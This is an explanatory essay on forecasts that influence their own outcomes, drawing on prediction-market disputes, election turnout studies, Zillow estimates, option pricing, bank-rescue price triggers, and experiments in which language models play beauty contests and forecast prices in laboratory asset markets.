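Polymarket, a large real-money betting site, already uses a form of self-resolution when people dispute an outcome. *Mantic Monday*, a January 2026 column by Scott Alexander on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the procedure. Holders of the cryptocurrency UMA stake tokens and vote on the answer, and the losing voters forfeit tokens to the winners. Each voter therefore wants to vote with the majority, as in Keynes's beauty contest.

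The reaction function jumps at one half, and a unanimous vote for either answer is consistent. Voters have two reasons to choose the true answer. It is the obvious one to coordinate on, and UMA loses value if people stop trusting the votes. The second reason is weak for small holders, who would lose their own stake by opposing a false majority and would hardly affect UMA's reputation.

A dispute about Volodymyr Zelensky's clothes shows what happens when the truth isn't obvious. Traders bet more than $100 million on whether the Ukrainian president, who had vowed not to wear a suit until the war was over, would wear one. When he appeared in a smart jacket at the Pope's funeral, most news organisations did not call it a suit, and the voters chose NO. He kept wearing borderline outfits, and journalists began to call them suits. Voters were supposed to follow both their earlier decisions and the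 press, but the two now conflicted. They changed sides several times before settling on NO.

Alexander considers only one of the disputes he describes a real breakdown. In early 2025 the United States and Ukraine appeared to agree on a minerals deal, but voters decided that it did not count. In March, holders of YES shares asked for another vote while Polymarket's staff were away and few people were voting. The vote was moving towards YES when, with two minutes left, an employee announced that Polymarket favoured NO. Voters almost always follow such announcements because they expect one another to, but this time they had no time to switch. Polymarket then changed its recommendation to YES, and the final vote was 99 per cent YES. Alexander attributes the change to Polymarket's wish to keep its record of being followed.

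In this case, the expected outcome determined the announcement, which is the reverse of what normally happens. Such failures seem to be rare, though. Alexander notes that Polymarket resolves about a thousand markets a month, and he thinks its voters have handled most disputes about as well as anyone could.

### People who settle a bet by acting

On some real-money markets, one person can decide the result without trading. Late in 2025, people bet on which words executives would use on an earnings call with investors held by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. At the end of the call, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that he had been following the market and recited "Bitcoin, Ethereum, Blockchain, Staking, and Web3". He later called this trolling. Money is an unlikely motive, since *Mantic Monday* puts the market at about $50,000 and Armstrong's fortune at $10 billion.

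Whether such a market has a consistent price depends on the speaker's intentions. If traders know that the speaker will read out every word on the list, each word should trade at 100 per cent. If the speaker wants to embarrass the traders and says only the words trading below 50 per cent, no price is consistent. The bettors on Coinbase's call had to guess whether Armstrong was watching the market and what would amuse him.

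For people who do want the money, the incentive to cause an event depends on how much they can win, which is limited in a small market. In January 2026 the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, ended a briefing after 64 minutes and 24 seconds. Traders on the betting site Kalshi had put the chance of a briefing shorter than 65 minutes at 2 per cent, and many people online concluded that Leavitt had bet on it. Alexander quotes a commentator, Alan Cole, who calculated that Leavitt could have won only about $4,000, a small sum to risk such a job for. With thousands of small markets open, some events priced at 2 per cent will happen without anyone trying to cause them.

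Changing the evidence used to settle a market can be easier than changing the event. One Polymarket contract asked whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, and its rules named the maps of the Institute for the Study of War as the deciding source. The price had fallen almost to zero. Then, a few hours before the deadline, the Institute's map showed the town in Russian hands, although Russia had not captured it. Polymarket resolved the market to YES, and the advance later disappeared from the map. The Institute called the change unapproved and dismissed a member of staff, who Alexander presumes was involved. He estimates that the winnings were probably in the middle six figures.

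## How far do published forecasts move real outcomes?

Outside betting markets, the influence of a forecast is hard to measure because a good forecast matches the outcome whether or not it had any effect. If it rains on 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance and on 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance, the frequency of rain rises one for one with the forecast because the two share a cause, not because the forecast affects the weather. To estimate a reaction function, researchers need to know what would have happened after a different announcement. They look for something that changed the forecast but could not have affected the outcome in any other way. Random assignment is the best option, though a software update or a mistake can sometimes serve.

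The slope determines how much the rival views matter in practice. When the slope is close to zero, someone who reasons through a single step reaches almost the same answer as someone who reasons without limit, and a forecaster who wants the best score gains little by exaggerating.

### Election forecasts and turnout

Before the 2016 US presidential election, published forecasts gave Hillary Clinton a 70 to 99 per cent chance of winning. She lost Michigan by 0.2 percentage points and Wisconsin by 0.8, and people have wondered since whether the forecasts kept some of her supporters at home.

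Westwood, Messing and Lelkes tested whether election forecasts affect voting in *Projecting Confidence* (2020), using an online game. In each of five rounds, 1,171 players were randomly assigned to one of two teams and could pay $1 to vote for their team. They gained $2 if it won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding, they saw their team's projected vote share and chance of winning, both drawn at random. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the chance of winning was 20 points from 50%, and by 6.9 when it was 40 points away. The projected vote share had no detectable effect.

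The players seem to have considered only whether the race looked close. They were not working out the value of a vote. Winning was worth $4 more than losing, so paying $1 to vote made sense only with at least a one in four chance of casting the deciding vote, and people voted far more often than that would justify. In a follow-up, telling them that the group had about 32 members or about 512 made no difference.

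A drop in turnout changes the result only if it affects one side more than the other. In the game, likely losers stayed away about as much as likely winners. If the same is true of real voters, the two drops in turnout roughly cancel and the slope is close to zero. Westwood and colleagues suspect real voters differ, because the websites that published these probabilities in 2016 had mostly left-leaning audiences.

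To see how steep the slope could get, suppose an extreme case in which only the leading candidate's supporters respond to the forecast, at the rate seen in the game. If the forecast showed an even race, turnout would be 60 per cent on both sides and she would get 52 per cent of the vote. Her vote share has a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Published chance of winning | Turnout on her side | Her vote share | True chance of winning |
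|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 75% |
| 60% | 58.3% | 51.3% | 67% |
| 63% | 57.8% | 51.1% | 64% |
| 75% | 55.8% | 50.2% | 52% |

The forecast that comes true is about 63 per cent. The slope there is about −0.9, nearly as steep as in the Amsterdam market with negative feedback. A forecaster who ignored the forecast's effect on the outcome and published 75 per cent would be wrong by 23 points.

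Survey evidence suggests a weaker response. In American election surveys from 1952 to 2016, people who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5 per cent less likely to vote. Even if a 90 per cent forecast gave all the leader's supporters that belief, and the belief caused the whole difference, the slope in the example would be only about −0.3. People who follow politics less closely may also be both worse at judging a race and less likely to vote, which could explain the gap. Since the other side's supporters read forecasts too, a slope between 0 and −0.3 seems more believable for a national election than −0.9.

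Exit polls leave much less doubt about the winner than forecasts do, and they can have larger effects. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls were released.

The way a forecaster presents the numbers also matters. In a separate survey experiment, 4,151 Americans read about an imaginary Senate race. Those who read that a candidate would get 55 per cent of the vote expected her to get 56.5 per cent. Others read a forecast based on the same simulated polls that gave her an 87 per cent chance of winning, and they expected her to get 64.6 per cent of the vote. Some had mistaken one kind of number for the other. But people also discounted the probability. Those who had read 87 per cent put her chance of winning at 70 per cent on average. Readers who discount a forecast respond to it less,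 which flattens the reaction function.

A forecasting error on the night of the 2018 congressional elections came close to a natural experiment. At about 8.15 p.m., FiveThirtyEight's live forecast gave the Republicans a 60 per cent chance of keeping the House of Representatives because of a faulty inference from partial vote counts. Republican odds on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50 per cent, and US government bond yields briefly rose by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. The forecast may have caused both movements, but traders could see the same partial counts, and some may have made the same mistake on their own.

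The 2018 episode is also some of the best evidence on how forecasts reach financial markets. There is little such evidence for betting odds quoted in the news or for forecasts made by AI systems. Odds express the chance of winning as a single number, the format that affected voting in the game, but Westwood and colleagues did not test whether people trust a betting market or an AI system as much as they trust a statistician.

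### House valuations

The property website Zillow publishes the Zestimate, an automated estimate of each home's value. Sellers consult it when they set an asking price and buyers when they make an offer. Zillow then uses the resulting prices to update its estimates, which creates a positive feedback loop.

A new school or a booming neighbourhood may raise both a home's Zestimate and its sale price. To isolate the estimate's effect, *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation* follows homes through the stages of a sale and uses changes to Zillow's algorithm, which alter a home's estimate without altering the home. Listing prices and sale outcomes responded significantly, and Zillow quickly revised its estimates for those homes and for comparable homes nearby. Yu (2020) also found that sale prices responded to outside shocks to the estimate, among 120,482 homes sold around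 Philadelphia.

The method has a weakness. An update that makes the algorithm more accurate moves estimates towards the prices homes would have fetched anyway, so sale prices would appear to follow the new estimates even if nobody had read them.

Errors can fade even when each stage influences the next. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each extra dollar on the estimate adds 60 cents to the asking price, each extra dollar on the asking price adds 70 cents to the sale price, and each extra dollar on the sale price adds 50 cents to later estimates. Each extra dollar on the original estimate then adds 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21 dollars to later estimates, so a $10,000 error shrinks to $2,100 after one round of sales and to $441 after two. *Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation* reports effects that were sizeable but below one at every stage, and simulated disturbances faded.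 The actual disturbance that followed the March 2020 declaration of a national emergency also faded within a few months.

This is the damped case in which Banach's theorem applies, so house prices should not stay stuck at an arbitrary level because of their history. Individual sellers can still lose from an error before it fades. *Online Property Valuation, Price Discovery, and Market Efficiency in the Housing Market* reports that owners with inflated estimates asked too much, then on average cut their prices by 2 per cent and took three days longer to sell. More of them also withdrew their homes from sale. The homes that sold still went for more than similar homes with estimates that were too low.

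Zillow's home-value estimates, called Zestimates, may do more good than harm on average. Carnegie Mellon University describes a study of more than 4,000 Pittsburgh homes in which researchers calculated that Zestimates raised buyers' surplus (the gap between what a home is worth to them and what they pay) by 5.4 per cent and sellers' profits by 4.2 per cent. With less uncertainty, sellers could wait for a buyer who valued the home highly. The calculation assumes that the estimates are right on average, so it provides little evidence about what happens when they are not.

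### Search results

A search engine predicts which pages people will find useful and puts those pages at the top, where people are more likely to click on them. Moritz Hardt and co-authors proposed the term "performative power" for a firm's ability to change people's behaviour in this way. Fybish and Susnjak point out that a firm with a lot of this power can use its predictions to steer people towards whatever is most profitable.

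Celestine Mendler-Dünner and co-authors measured how much the order of search results affects what people click. They wrote a browser extension that rearranged the results at random, then compared the clicks. Because the order was random, the quality of the pages could not explain the difference in clicks between arrangements.

A click experiment of this kind can show whether a ranking could sustain itself. As with songs given a false lead in the inverted music chart, a weaker page can stay on top if its position adds more to its share of clicks than its lower appeal takes away.

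### Option prices

A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price by a certain date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for the value of an option, using a derivation largely from Robert C. Merton. Most of its inputs are easy to look up. The main exception is the share's volatility, which measures how much its price fluctuates.

According to MacKenzie's *An Equation and Its Worlds* (2003), Black and Scholes found that their option-pricing formula only approximately fit a New York broker's records, and prices on the options exchange that opened in Chicago in 1973 differed from the formula even more. By the second half of the 1970s, the differences in Chicago were too small to matter economically.

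MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, argue that the Black-Scholes option-pricing formula succeeded partly because traders used it. Fischer Black sold sheets of theoretical prices, which traders used to find options that were expensive or cheap compared with others on the same share. If one option's price implied a volatility of 40 per cent a year for the share and another's implied 30 per cent, traders sold the first and bought the second, which brought the two figures closer together. The main statistical test of the formula was whether options on the same share with the same expiry date all implied the same volatility, so this trading helped the formula pass. It would have helped even if the shared figure had been a poor estimate of how much the share would move.

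The formula also helped make its own assumptions true. It assumes that traders can borrow freely, which US rules prevented in 1973. Regulators later let options dealers borrow the full cost of their hedges (trades that offset an option's risk), provided the hedges stayed close to the size the formula gave.

The formula's good fit to option prices ended with the stock market crash of 19 October 1987. Under the formula's assumptions about share prices, the fall in one US index future that day had a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁶⁰. Option prices have departed systematically from the formula ever since. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford use the crash as their main example of a model whose use undermines its own assumptions. Investors who hedge according to such a model sell shares as prices fall. If enough do so at once, their selling steepens the fall, but the model assumes that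 their trades don't affect the price.

It is hard to tell how much of the earlier fit the formula caused. New technology and lower commissions were making the market more like the one in the formula anyway, and traders may simply have learned what options were worth. MacKenzie rejects this last explanation because the fit got worse again after 1987. But a formula can be right in one period and wrong in the next without having caused either result. Brisset (2017), in *On Performativity*, concludes from the same crash that the formula never became self-fulfilling at all. There was no similar market in which traders lacked the formula, so nobody can estimate how much it moved prices. Still, the records show how traders used the formula to change prices, which makes some influence very likely.

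### Epidemics and hospital patients

Epidemic forecasts probably have negative feedback, but its size is even harder to estimate. Suppose a model predicts 10,000 hospital admissions, the government closes schools, and 4,000 people are admitted. The forecast may have prevented 6,000 admissions or been 6,000 too high. Rising infections also frighten the public, so people might have stayed at home without any forecast.

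The outbreak example from Boeken and colleagues, in which every forecast is wrong, is a thought experiment rather than a measurement. They mention that some Covid-19 forecasters reduced the problem by predicting only a short time ahead, when new public health measures would have little effect on the numbers. Most people who will enter hospital next week are already infected, so next week's admissions barely depend on the forecast. A three-month forecast gives officials much more time to act, which also makes it harder to check.

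Hospitals face the same problem on a smaller scale with individual patients, where it is easier to measure. Fybish and Susnjak describe models that predict which patients will soon be readmitted. Staff give high-risk patients extra follow-up care, which prevents some readmissions. Suppose 30 per cent of a group would return without this care and 20 per cent with it, and the hospital provides it when the forecast is above 25 per cent. As in the outbreak example, no forecast can then be correct, and retraining makes the model's forecasts alternate between 30 and 20 per cent.

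The hospital has thousands of separate cases to compare, unlike a government in an epidemic. If the hospital judged it ethical, it could hide the forecasts for some randomly chosen patients and compare their return rate with that of the other patients.

### When a price triggers a rescue

In the cases so far, people choose how to respond to a forecast, but some policies build the response into a rule or an official's job. *Market Based Mechanisms* (2021) gives the examples of carbon-trading schemes that respond to permit prices and bank regulators who use the prices of a bank's securities to decide whether to intervene. A bank's share price is a forecast of what the bank is worth, including the effects of any intervention, so the price and the regulator's decision depend on each other.

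*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) shows that there may be no consistent price when a regulator uses the price to decide whether to intervene. Suppose a bank's shares are worth between $2 and $8 without a rescue, and a rescue adds $2. Traders know the value without a rescue, but the regulator sees only the price and wants to rescue the bank if that value is below $5. A bank worth $3.50 should trade at $5.50, because traders expect a rescue. A healthy bank worth $5.50 should also trade at $5.50, because traders don't expect one, so the regulator can't tell from the price which bank to rescue.

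No prices for the two banks are consistent with the regulator's response to them. If both banks trade at the same price, the regulator cannot tell them apart and must treat them alike, which leaves the healthy bank worth $2 more than the weak one. If they trade at different prices, the regulator can tell which is which and rescues only the weak one, which makes both worth $5.50.

The regulator can escape the contradiction if it has some independent information. In this example, if the regulator's own estimate is always within $1 of the true value, it can distinguish $3.50 from $5.50, and the right decisions are an equilibrium. If the estimate is only slightly more accurate than that, there are also equilibria in which the regulator rescues some healthy banks. If the error can exceed $1, no equilibrium exists. Market prices are therefore a poor substitute for bank inspections, because regulators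 need the inspections to interpret the prices. Bond and colleagues suggest that in a real market without an equilibrium, trade would break down because dealers would refuse to quote prices at which they would lose money.

In their model, two-way influence can also hide an effect. A company's share price falls when its chief executive performs badly but rises when traders expect the board to appoint a better one. A researcher who compares prices with dismissals may then find only a weak relationship, even if the board watches the price closely. A shared cause can produce the opposite error, making a forecast look more influential than it is.

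### Testing price triggers in the laboratory

After the 2008 financial crisis, some economists proposed using share prices to trigger the conversion of contingent capital bonds, which turn into shares when a bank is in trouble. Conversion reduces the bank's debts when it can hardly raise money. Depending on the terms, it can also make the existing shares more or less valuable. Sundaresan and Wang (2015), in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger*, prove that a market trigger does not give a unique equilibrium if people expect conversion to transfer value between shareholders and holders of these bonds.

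The contingent capital bonds that banks have issued use accounting figures as triggers for conversion, so there are no market data on price triggers. *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers* (Davis, Korenok and Prescott, 2013) tested price triggers in 34 laboratory sessions with 424 students. Groups of ten traders bought and sold an asset with a basic value between $2 and $8 in laboratory money, and conversion either raised or lowered the value by $2. In some sessions, conversion was automatic if the median price was below $5. In others, students playing regulators saw the price and earned money for converting only when the basic value was below $5.

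The theory makes a different prediction for each design.

| Effect of conversion | Automatic trigger | Regulator who sees only the price |
|---|---|---|
| Adds $2 | no equilibrium for values from $3 to $5 | no equilibrium for values from $3 to $7 |
| Removes $2 | two equilibria for values from $5 to $7 | one equilibrium for every value |

An asset with a basic value of $5.50 can have two equilibrium prices if conversion would lower that value by $2. If traders expect no conversion, the price is $5.50 and no conversion occurs. If they expect conversion, the price is $3.50, which triggers it.

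Without conversion, prices were usually within about 20 cents of the basic value. With conversion, mistakes were common when the value was close to $5. The next table gives the range of values where each design did worst and how often it led to the wrong decision there.

| Effect of conversion | Decision made by | Range of values | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds $2 | Automatic trigger | $4.40 to $4.99 | 58% |
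| Adds $2 | Regulator | $5.00 to $5.59 | 50% |
| Removes $2 | Automatic trigger | $5.00 to $5.59 | 67% |
| Removes $2 | Regulator | $5.00 to $5.59 | 45% |

The theory correctly predicted mistakes, but they occurred in a narrower range than it implied. With an automatic trigger that added $2, no equilibrium exists for any basic value from $3 to $5, yet mistakes were largely confined to values just below $5. The prices suggest why. An asset with a basic value of $4.70 is worth $6.70 after conversion, but assets in that range traded about $1.60 below their converted value, which put their prices close to the $5 trigger. Traders wanted to buy something worth $6.70, but if they bid the price above $5, there would be no conversion. This pulled the price towards the threshold, as in the self-referential bet that Garrabrant and colleagues studied. For lower basic values, the price could rise a good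 deal without reaching $5.

Regulators also made many mistakes when conversion removed $2, although theory predicts a single equilibrium. In that equilibrium no asset trades between $3 and $5, so a regulator should always know how to interpret the price. But traders did not fully allow for the conversion, and some prices fell in that range. Regulators seem to have responded with a simple cutoff, much like the automatic trigger.

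Bond and colleagues proposed a prediction market as a remedy. If shares trade at $5.50 and a ticket that pays $1 after a conversion trades at 95 cents, the regulator can infer that the basic value is about $3.50. If the ticket costs 5 cents, the basic value is about $5.50. When Davis and colleagues added such tickets, prices became more informative, but the number of wrong decisions hardly fell. The tickets were also self-referential, because their price influenced the decision that determined their payout.

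The Cleveland Fed's *Using Economic Experiments to Improve Contingent Convertible Capital Bonds* (2018) describes a second experiment, with 234 students, in which each regulator had a 50 per cent chance of independently learning the basic value. Traders knew this but tended to price the asset as if regulators always knew the value, so regulators who had not learned it often made the wrong decision. When conversion added value, these mistakes outweighed the benefit of the extra information, and the automatic trigger did better overall. When conversion removed value, regulators made fewer mistakes than the automatic trigger. Davis and Prescott (2017) found this result clearest when regulators had their own information or incentives not to convert.

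## Do language models settle where people do?

The traders in the experiments on price triggers were students. In other laboratory games, researchers have replaced the human players with large language models, often using nearly the same instructions. These models were already trained, and the games did not train them further. Each model received the rules and any earlier results as text and replied with a number.

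### Beauty contests

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models play the first round of each of 16 guessing games that other researchers had run with people. Each prompt described the other players and told the model that it had the same skills and education as they did. Every model answered every prompt 50 times, with no memory of its earlier answers. The table shows average guesses in three games where the target was two thirds of the average.

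| Guesser | 18 players, students | 18 players, game theory conference | 2 players, first-year students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36.7 | 19.0 | 35.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 21.6 | 23.6 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 20.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 15.3 | 21.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 7.4 | 22.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 0.7 | 18.7 |

In the first game, Nagel's, all five models guessed far lower than the students. Alekseenko and colleagues call this more sophisticated play, but a lower guess isn't always a better one. Since the students averaged 36.7, the best guess was about 24.5. The two GPT models came within 2.5 of it, while Llama's average was further from it than the students' average was.

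The models adjusted their guesses to descriptions of their opponents. Gemini averaged 24.9 against people with low scores on a test of whether they check their first intuition, and 0.4 against people with high scores. But some adjustments went in the wrong direction. When the prompt described first-year economics students instead of students from various faculties, all five models guessed higher, and Llama's average rose from 2.8 to 15.9. The real first-year students had averaged 29.3, lower than Nagel's students from various faculties.

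In the two-player game, 0 can't lose, so the choice of opponent should make no difference. The models still averaged between 19 and 26 against a first-year student. Against someone from a conference audience, Llama averaged 0.9, so it often correctly chose 0.

Newer models don't necessarily predict people better. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) entered models in beauty contests against recorded guesses from MobLab, an online platform for economics games. They also gave the models multiple-choice questions from the International Economics Olympiad.

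| Model | Beauty contests won | Olympiad questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 96% |

GPT-4.1, the oldest model in the table, tied for the most wins despite having the lowest Olympiad score. The win rates are more useful for comparing models with each other than with people, because a player's chance of winning depends on the size of the group.

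### Model size and repeated play

Alekseenko and colleagues also gave Nagel's game to Llama models with different numbers of parameters, the adjustable values in a neural network. The average guess was 53.0 with 1 billion parameters, 38.7 with 3 billion, 42.5 with 8 billion, 34.1 with 70 billion and 17.7 with 405 billion. Larger models tended to guess lower, although the 8-billion-parameter model guessed higher than the 3-billion-parameter one.

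Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found a similar but weaker pattern in six models from the Qwen 2.5 family. Guesses fell steadily with model size at three of five temperatures (a setting that controls how random the replies are), but only if two of the six models are excluded. The remaining four would line up in the predicted order by chance one time in 24. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, was one of the two exceptions and guessed 44.4 at every temperature. This is two thirds of two thirds of 100, the highest reasonable guess after two steps of elimination, and is much too high to be a good guess against people. The other exception, with 3 billion parameters, guessed about 0.9 or about 44.5, depending on how coarsely Teo had rounded its parameters to save memory.

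Guesses from copies of one model also didn't vary the way human guesses do. Human guesses cluster around 33 and 22, with some elsewhere, while each model's guesses were mostly one or two numbers. Raising the temperature spread the guesses more widely around those numbers but didn't produce the human clusters.

Teo concludes that a model's depth of reasoning depends on its size and stays fixed during play. The evidence that it stays fixed comes from a public goods game, not a repeated beauty contest. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put in a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so the group gains but the contributor loses. Over ten rounds, people cut their contributions by an average of 0.91 tokens a round. The models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. Even when the prompt identified the final round, the largest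 model contributed its usual amount at four of the five temperatures.

When Teo told that model what the others had contributed on average, it gave about half a token more for each extra token from them, as many people do. But it didn't reduce its contributions over the rounds of an actual game.

People may contribute less over time because others disappoint them, which has no counterpart in a guessing game. Applying this result to beauty contests is therefore risky, and some evidence counts against it. Lu (2025), in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, had several types of model play a beauty contest repeatedly. The models used between zero and one step of reasoning, fewer than people did in earlier experiments, but their guesses moved towards the equilibrium in a similar way.

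### When people expect models to reason well

In markets that mix people and machines, the outcome also depends on what people expect the machines to do. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a three-player beauty contest, first against other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. They guessed 29 on average against people and 23 against the models, and the share choosing 0 rose from 4 to 15 per cent.

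Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize. Both models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, chose 50.

The students' mistake did not hurt their results, because any guess below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50. In a larger group it could have. If nine opponents chose 50, a student who chose 0 would lose, because the target would be 30, which is closer to 50 than to 0.

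The students may also have guessed lower because they had more practice by the time they faced the models. In one of the four sessions, the matching game against people came first. Without that session, the gap between the averages falls from 6 to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant. The increase in zeros stays about the same size but is only marginally significant.

### Price forecasting with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

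The Amsterdam markets test whether models respond to the direction of feedback. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) repeated Heemeijer et al.'s comparison using six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in each market, with a prompt close to the instructions given to human participants.

The broad contrast between negative and positive feedback was the same for the models as for people. Under negative feedback, the price reached 60 in 10 to 15 periods with GPT-4, about 25 with GPT-3.5, and about 10 with people. Under positive feedback, GPT-3.5 produced large, slow price waves, while GPT-4 soon settled at a price slightly above 60. Both models extrapolated trends under positive feedback but showed little sign of doing so under negative feedback. GPT-4 gave the latest price change about the same weight as people did, and GPT-3.5 gave it more.

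GPT-3.5 was slow under negative feedback because its forecasts stayed close to recent prices, which corrects errors only gradually in this market.

The results also depended on how many of its own earlier replies each copy could see, a setting unrelated to the market. Every copy saw the full price history regardless. GPT-4's prices settled when each copy could see three or more of its replies, but did not settle under either kind of feedback when it could see only one.

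The models wrote a reason before each forecast, but these reasons are an uncertain guide to why a bubble burst. In one GPT-3.5 market, the price stopped rising when a single copy of the model lowered its forecast by 2.5, even though its written reason was that the upward trend would continue. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the lower number to randomness in the reply.

The copies' forecasting rules were more alike than people's. Huang and colleagues found the same lack of variety in a wider range of tasks, where the leading general-purpose models reproduced only 53 to 70 per cent of the standard deviation in human answers. Disagreement among forecasters helped steady the markets with long-horizon forecasts, so a market of near-identical forecasters may be less stable if they follow trends, though their similarity does no harm if they all forecast 60.

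### Bubbles among copies of one model

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, observed both outcomes when they tested 15 models in the asset market where five of six human groups had formed bubbles. Each market again had six forecasters and lasted 50 periods, and the computer set the current price from their forecasts of the next one, at

(average forecast + 3)/1.05.

As in the human experiment, the instructions omitted the equation but gave the dividend and the interest rate, which imply the fundamental value of 60. The computer accepted forecasts up to 1,000 and displayed the limit only to forecasters who tried to exceed it.

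Saxena and colleagues defined a bubble as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row. Five models produced bubbles in at least some runs.

| Forecasters | Runs | Runs with a bubble | Average highest price | Periods to reach peak | Periods to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 83% | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 100% | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
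| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |

Alibaba's Qwen3-14B came closest to the human results overall, although its bubbles grew faster and took longer to deflate.

Three other models stayed at or very near 60. Gemini 3 Flash forecast exactly 60 every time, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always did, and prices with GPT-5 Mini moved only slightly. The remaining seven models produced no bubbles but didn't settle on the fundamental value either. For example, the price averaged about 76 with GPT-4o Mini and fluctuated around 60 with GPT-4.1. With each of these seven models, at least 79 per cent of the forecasters made statistically biased predictions.

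In this market, prices can keep rising just as everyone forecasts if their distance from 60 grows by 5 per cent each period, at least until they near the limit. For example, if everyone expects 70.5 next period, the current price is 70, so the distance grows from 10 to 10.5. At that rate, it would take about 92 periods to grow from 10 to 900. Prices rose faster than this in every o3-mini bubble and nearly all of Qwen3-14B's. The forecasters in these bubbles were extrapolating a trend that their own forecasts created, and had not found a second way for their forecasts to come true.

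Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles come from models of middling ability that extrapolate aggressively. Weaker models tend to extend trends too cautiously to start a bubble, while the strongest usually calculate 60. They identified this pattern after seeing how the 15 models behaved, so it needs testing on other models.

The evidence is firmer on what reasoning does within a single model. Qwen3-14B can write out a chain of reasoning before it answers, and users can switch this off. Bubbles formed in all 20 runs with reasoning on and in none of the 40 with it off. In another 40 runs, reasoning stayed off but a prompt encouraged the model to consider curved trends, such as exponential growth, and bubbles formed in 52 per cent of them. For this model, more reasoning made the market less stable, because it helped the model describe the trend better but did not lead it to the fundamental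 value.

### Markets with several models

Copies of one model usually produced the same kind of market every time. Saxena and colleagues then mixed six different models. Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think had always formed bubbles in markets of their own copies, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini had stayed near 60, and R1-Llama and Gemma had done neither.

This market formed a bubble in 52 per cent of 50 runs. The price stayed calm throughout in 30 per cent of runs, and in 12 per cent the large swings came only in the second half. Making the models' replies less random did not make the outcome predictable. At the lowest temperature tested, 11 of 20 runs formed a bubble.

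Two bubble-forming models could not have produced the highest of these prices alone. If Gemini and GPT-5 Mini had both kept forecasting 60, the price could not have passed about 655, even if the other four had forecast 1,000. Prices rose well above that, so at least one of the two must have changed its forecasts.

The researchers placed either Gemini or GPT-5 Mini in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both models began by forecasting 60, then switched to following the trend as prices rose. The rewards favored this switch. If the five copies forecast 300, a sixth forecast of 60 lowers the current price from about 289 to 250, but it earns nothing unless the next price is within 7 of 60.

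| Sixth forecaster | Its average earnings per period | Periods to reach peak | Periods to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another Qwen3-14B | not compared | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 536 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

Gemini's written reasons referred to what the other forecasters were likely to predict, and it based its own forecasts on that. It earned more than the Qwen copies, and bubbles rose and collapsed faster with it in the market. GPT-5 Mini moved more cautiously from the fundamental value to the trend. It earned less, and bubbles took longer to build. Both earned far less than the maximum of 1,300, so neither predicted exactly what the others would do.

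The heuristic switching model describes the same kind of behaviour. It also explains why a language model's forecast of 60 among its own copies is weak evidence of what it will forecast elsewhere. The forecast is accurate there because the other copies forecast 60 too.

### Why other studies find steadier markets

Several studies had suggested that language models would calm markets. Saxena and colleagues report that Henning and co-authors (2025) and Muntoni (2025) found older models less prone to bubbles than people, and that Wang and co-authors (2025) found that newer reasoning models kept to the fundamental value.

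Much of the disagreement comes from which models were tested. Anyone who had tested only the seven that did neither, or only the three that stayed near 60, would also have concluded that models are steadier than people. Even though o3-mini and GPT-5 Mini come from the same company, one always formed bubbles and the other never did.

The market's rules also matter. In the markets that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used, participants forecast one period ahead, and trend-following produced waves. In the *Machine Spirits* market, participants forecast two periods ahead, which can make trend-following explosive. GPT-3.5's waves and Qwen3-14B's bubbles may therefore reflect similar forecasting behavior under different rules.

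The mix of forecasters also matters, because the calmest models joined bubbles when enough of the others followed trends. But Saxena and colleagues studied only one group of six different models, and every market with five Qwen copies formed bubbles, so their results don't show how common unpredictable mixtures are.

Developers have released stronger models since these experiments. If the link with ability holds, the new models should forecast 60 among copies of themselves. Their behavior among weaker models or people is harder to predict, because Gemini's greater skill made the bubbles sharper.

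### Calculation or recall

Studies of people playing these games were published long before the models were trained, so a model that answers 0 in a beauty contest or 60 in an asset market may have worked out the answer or learned it from a textbook or paper.

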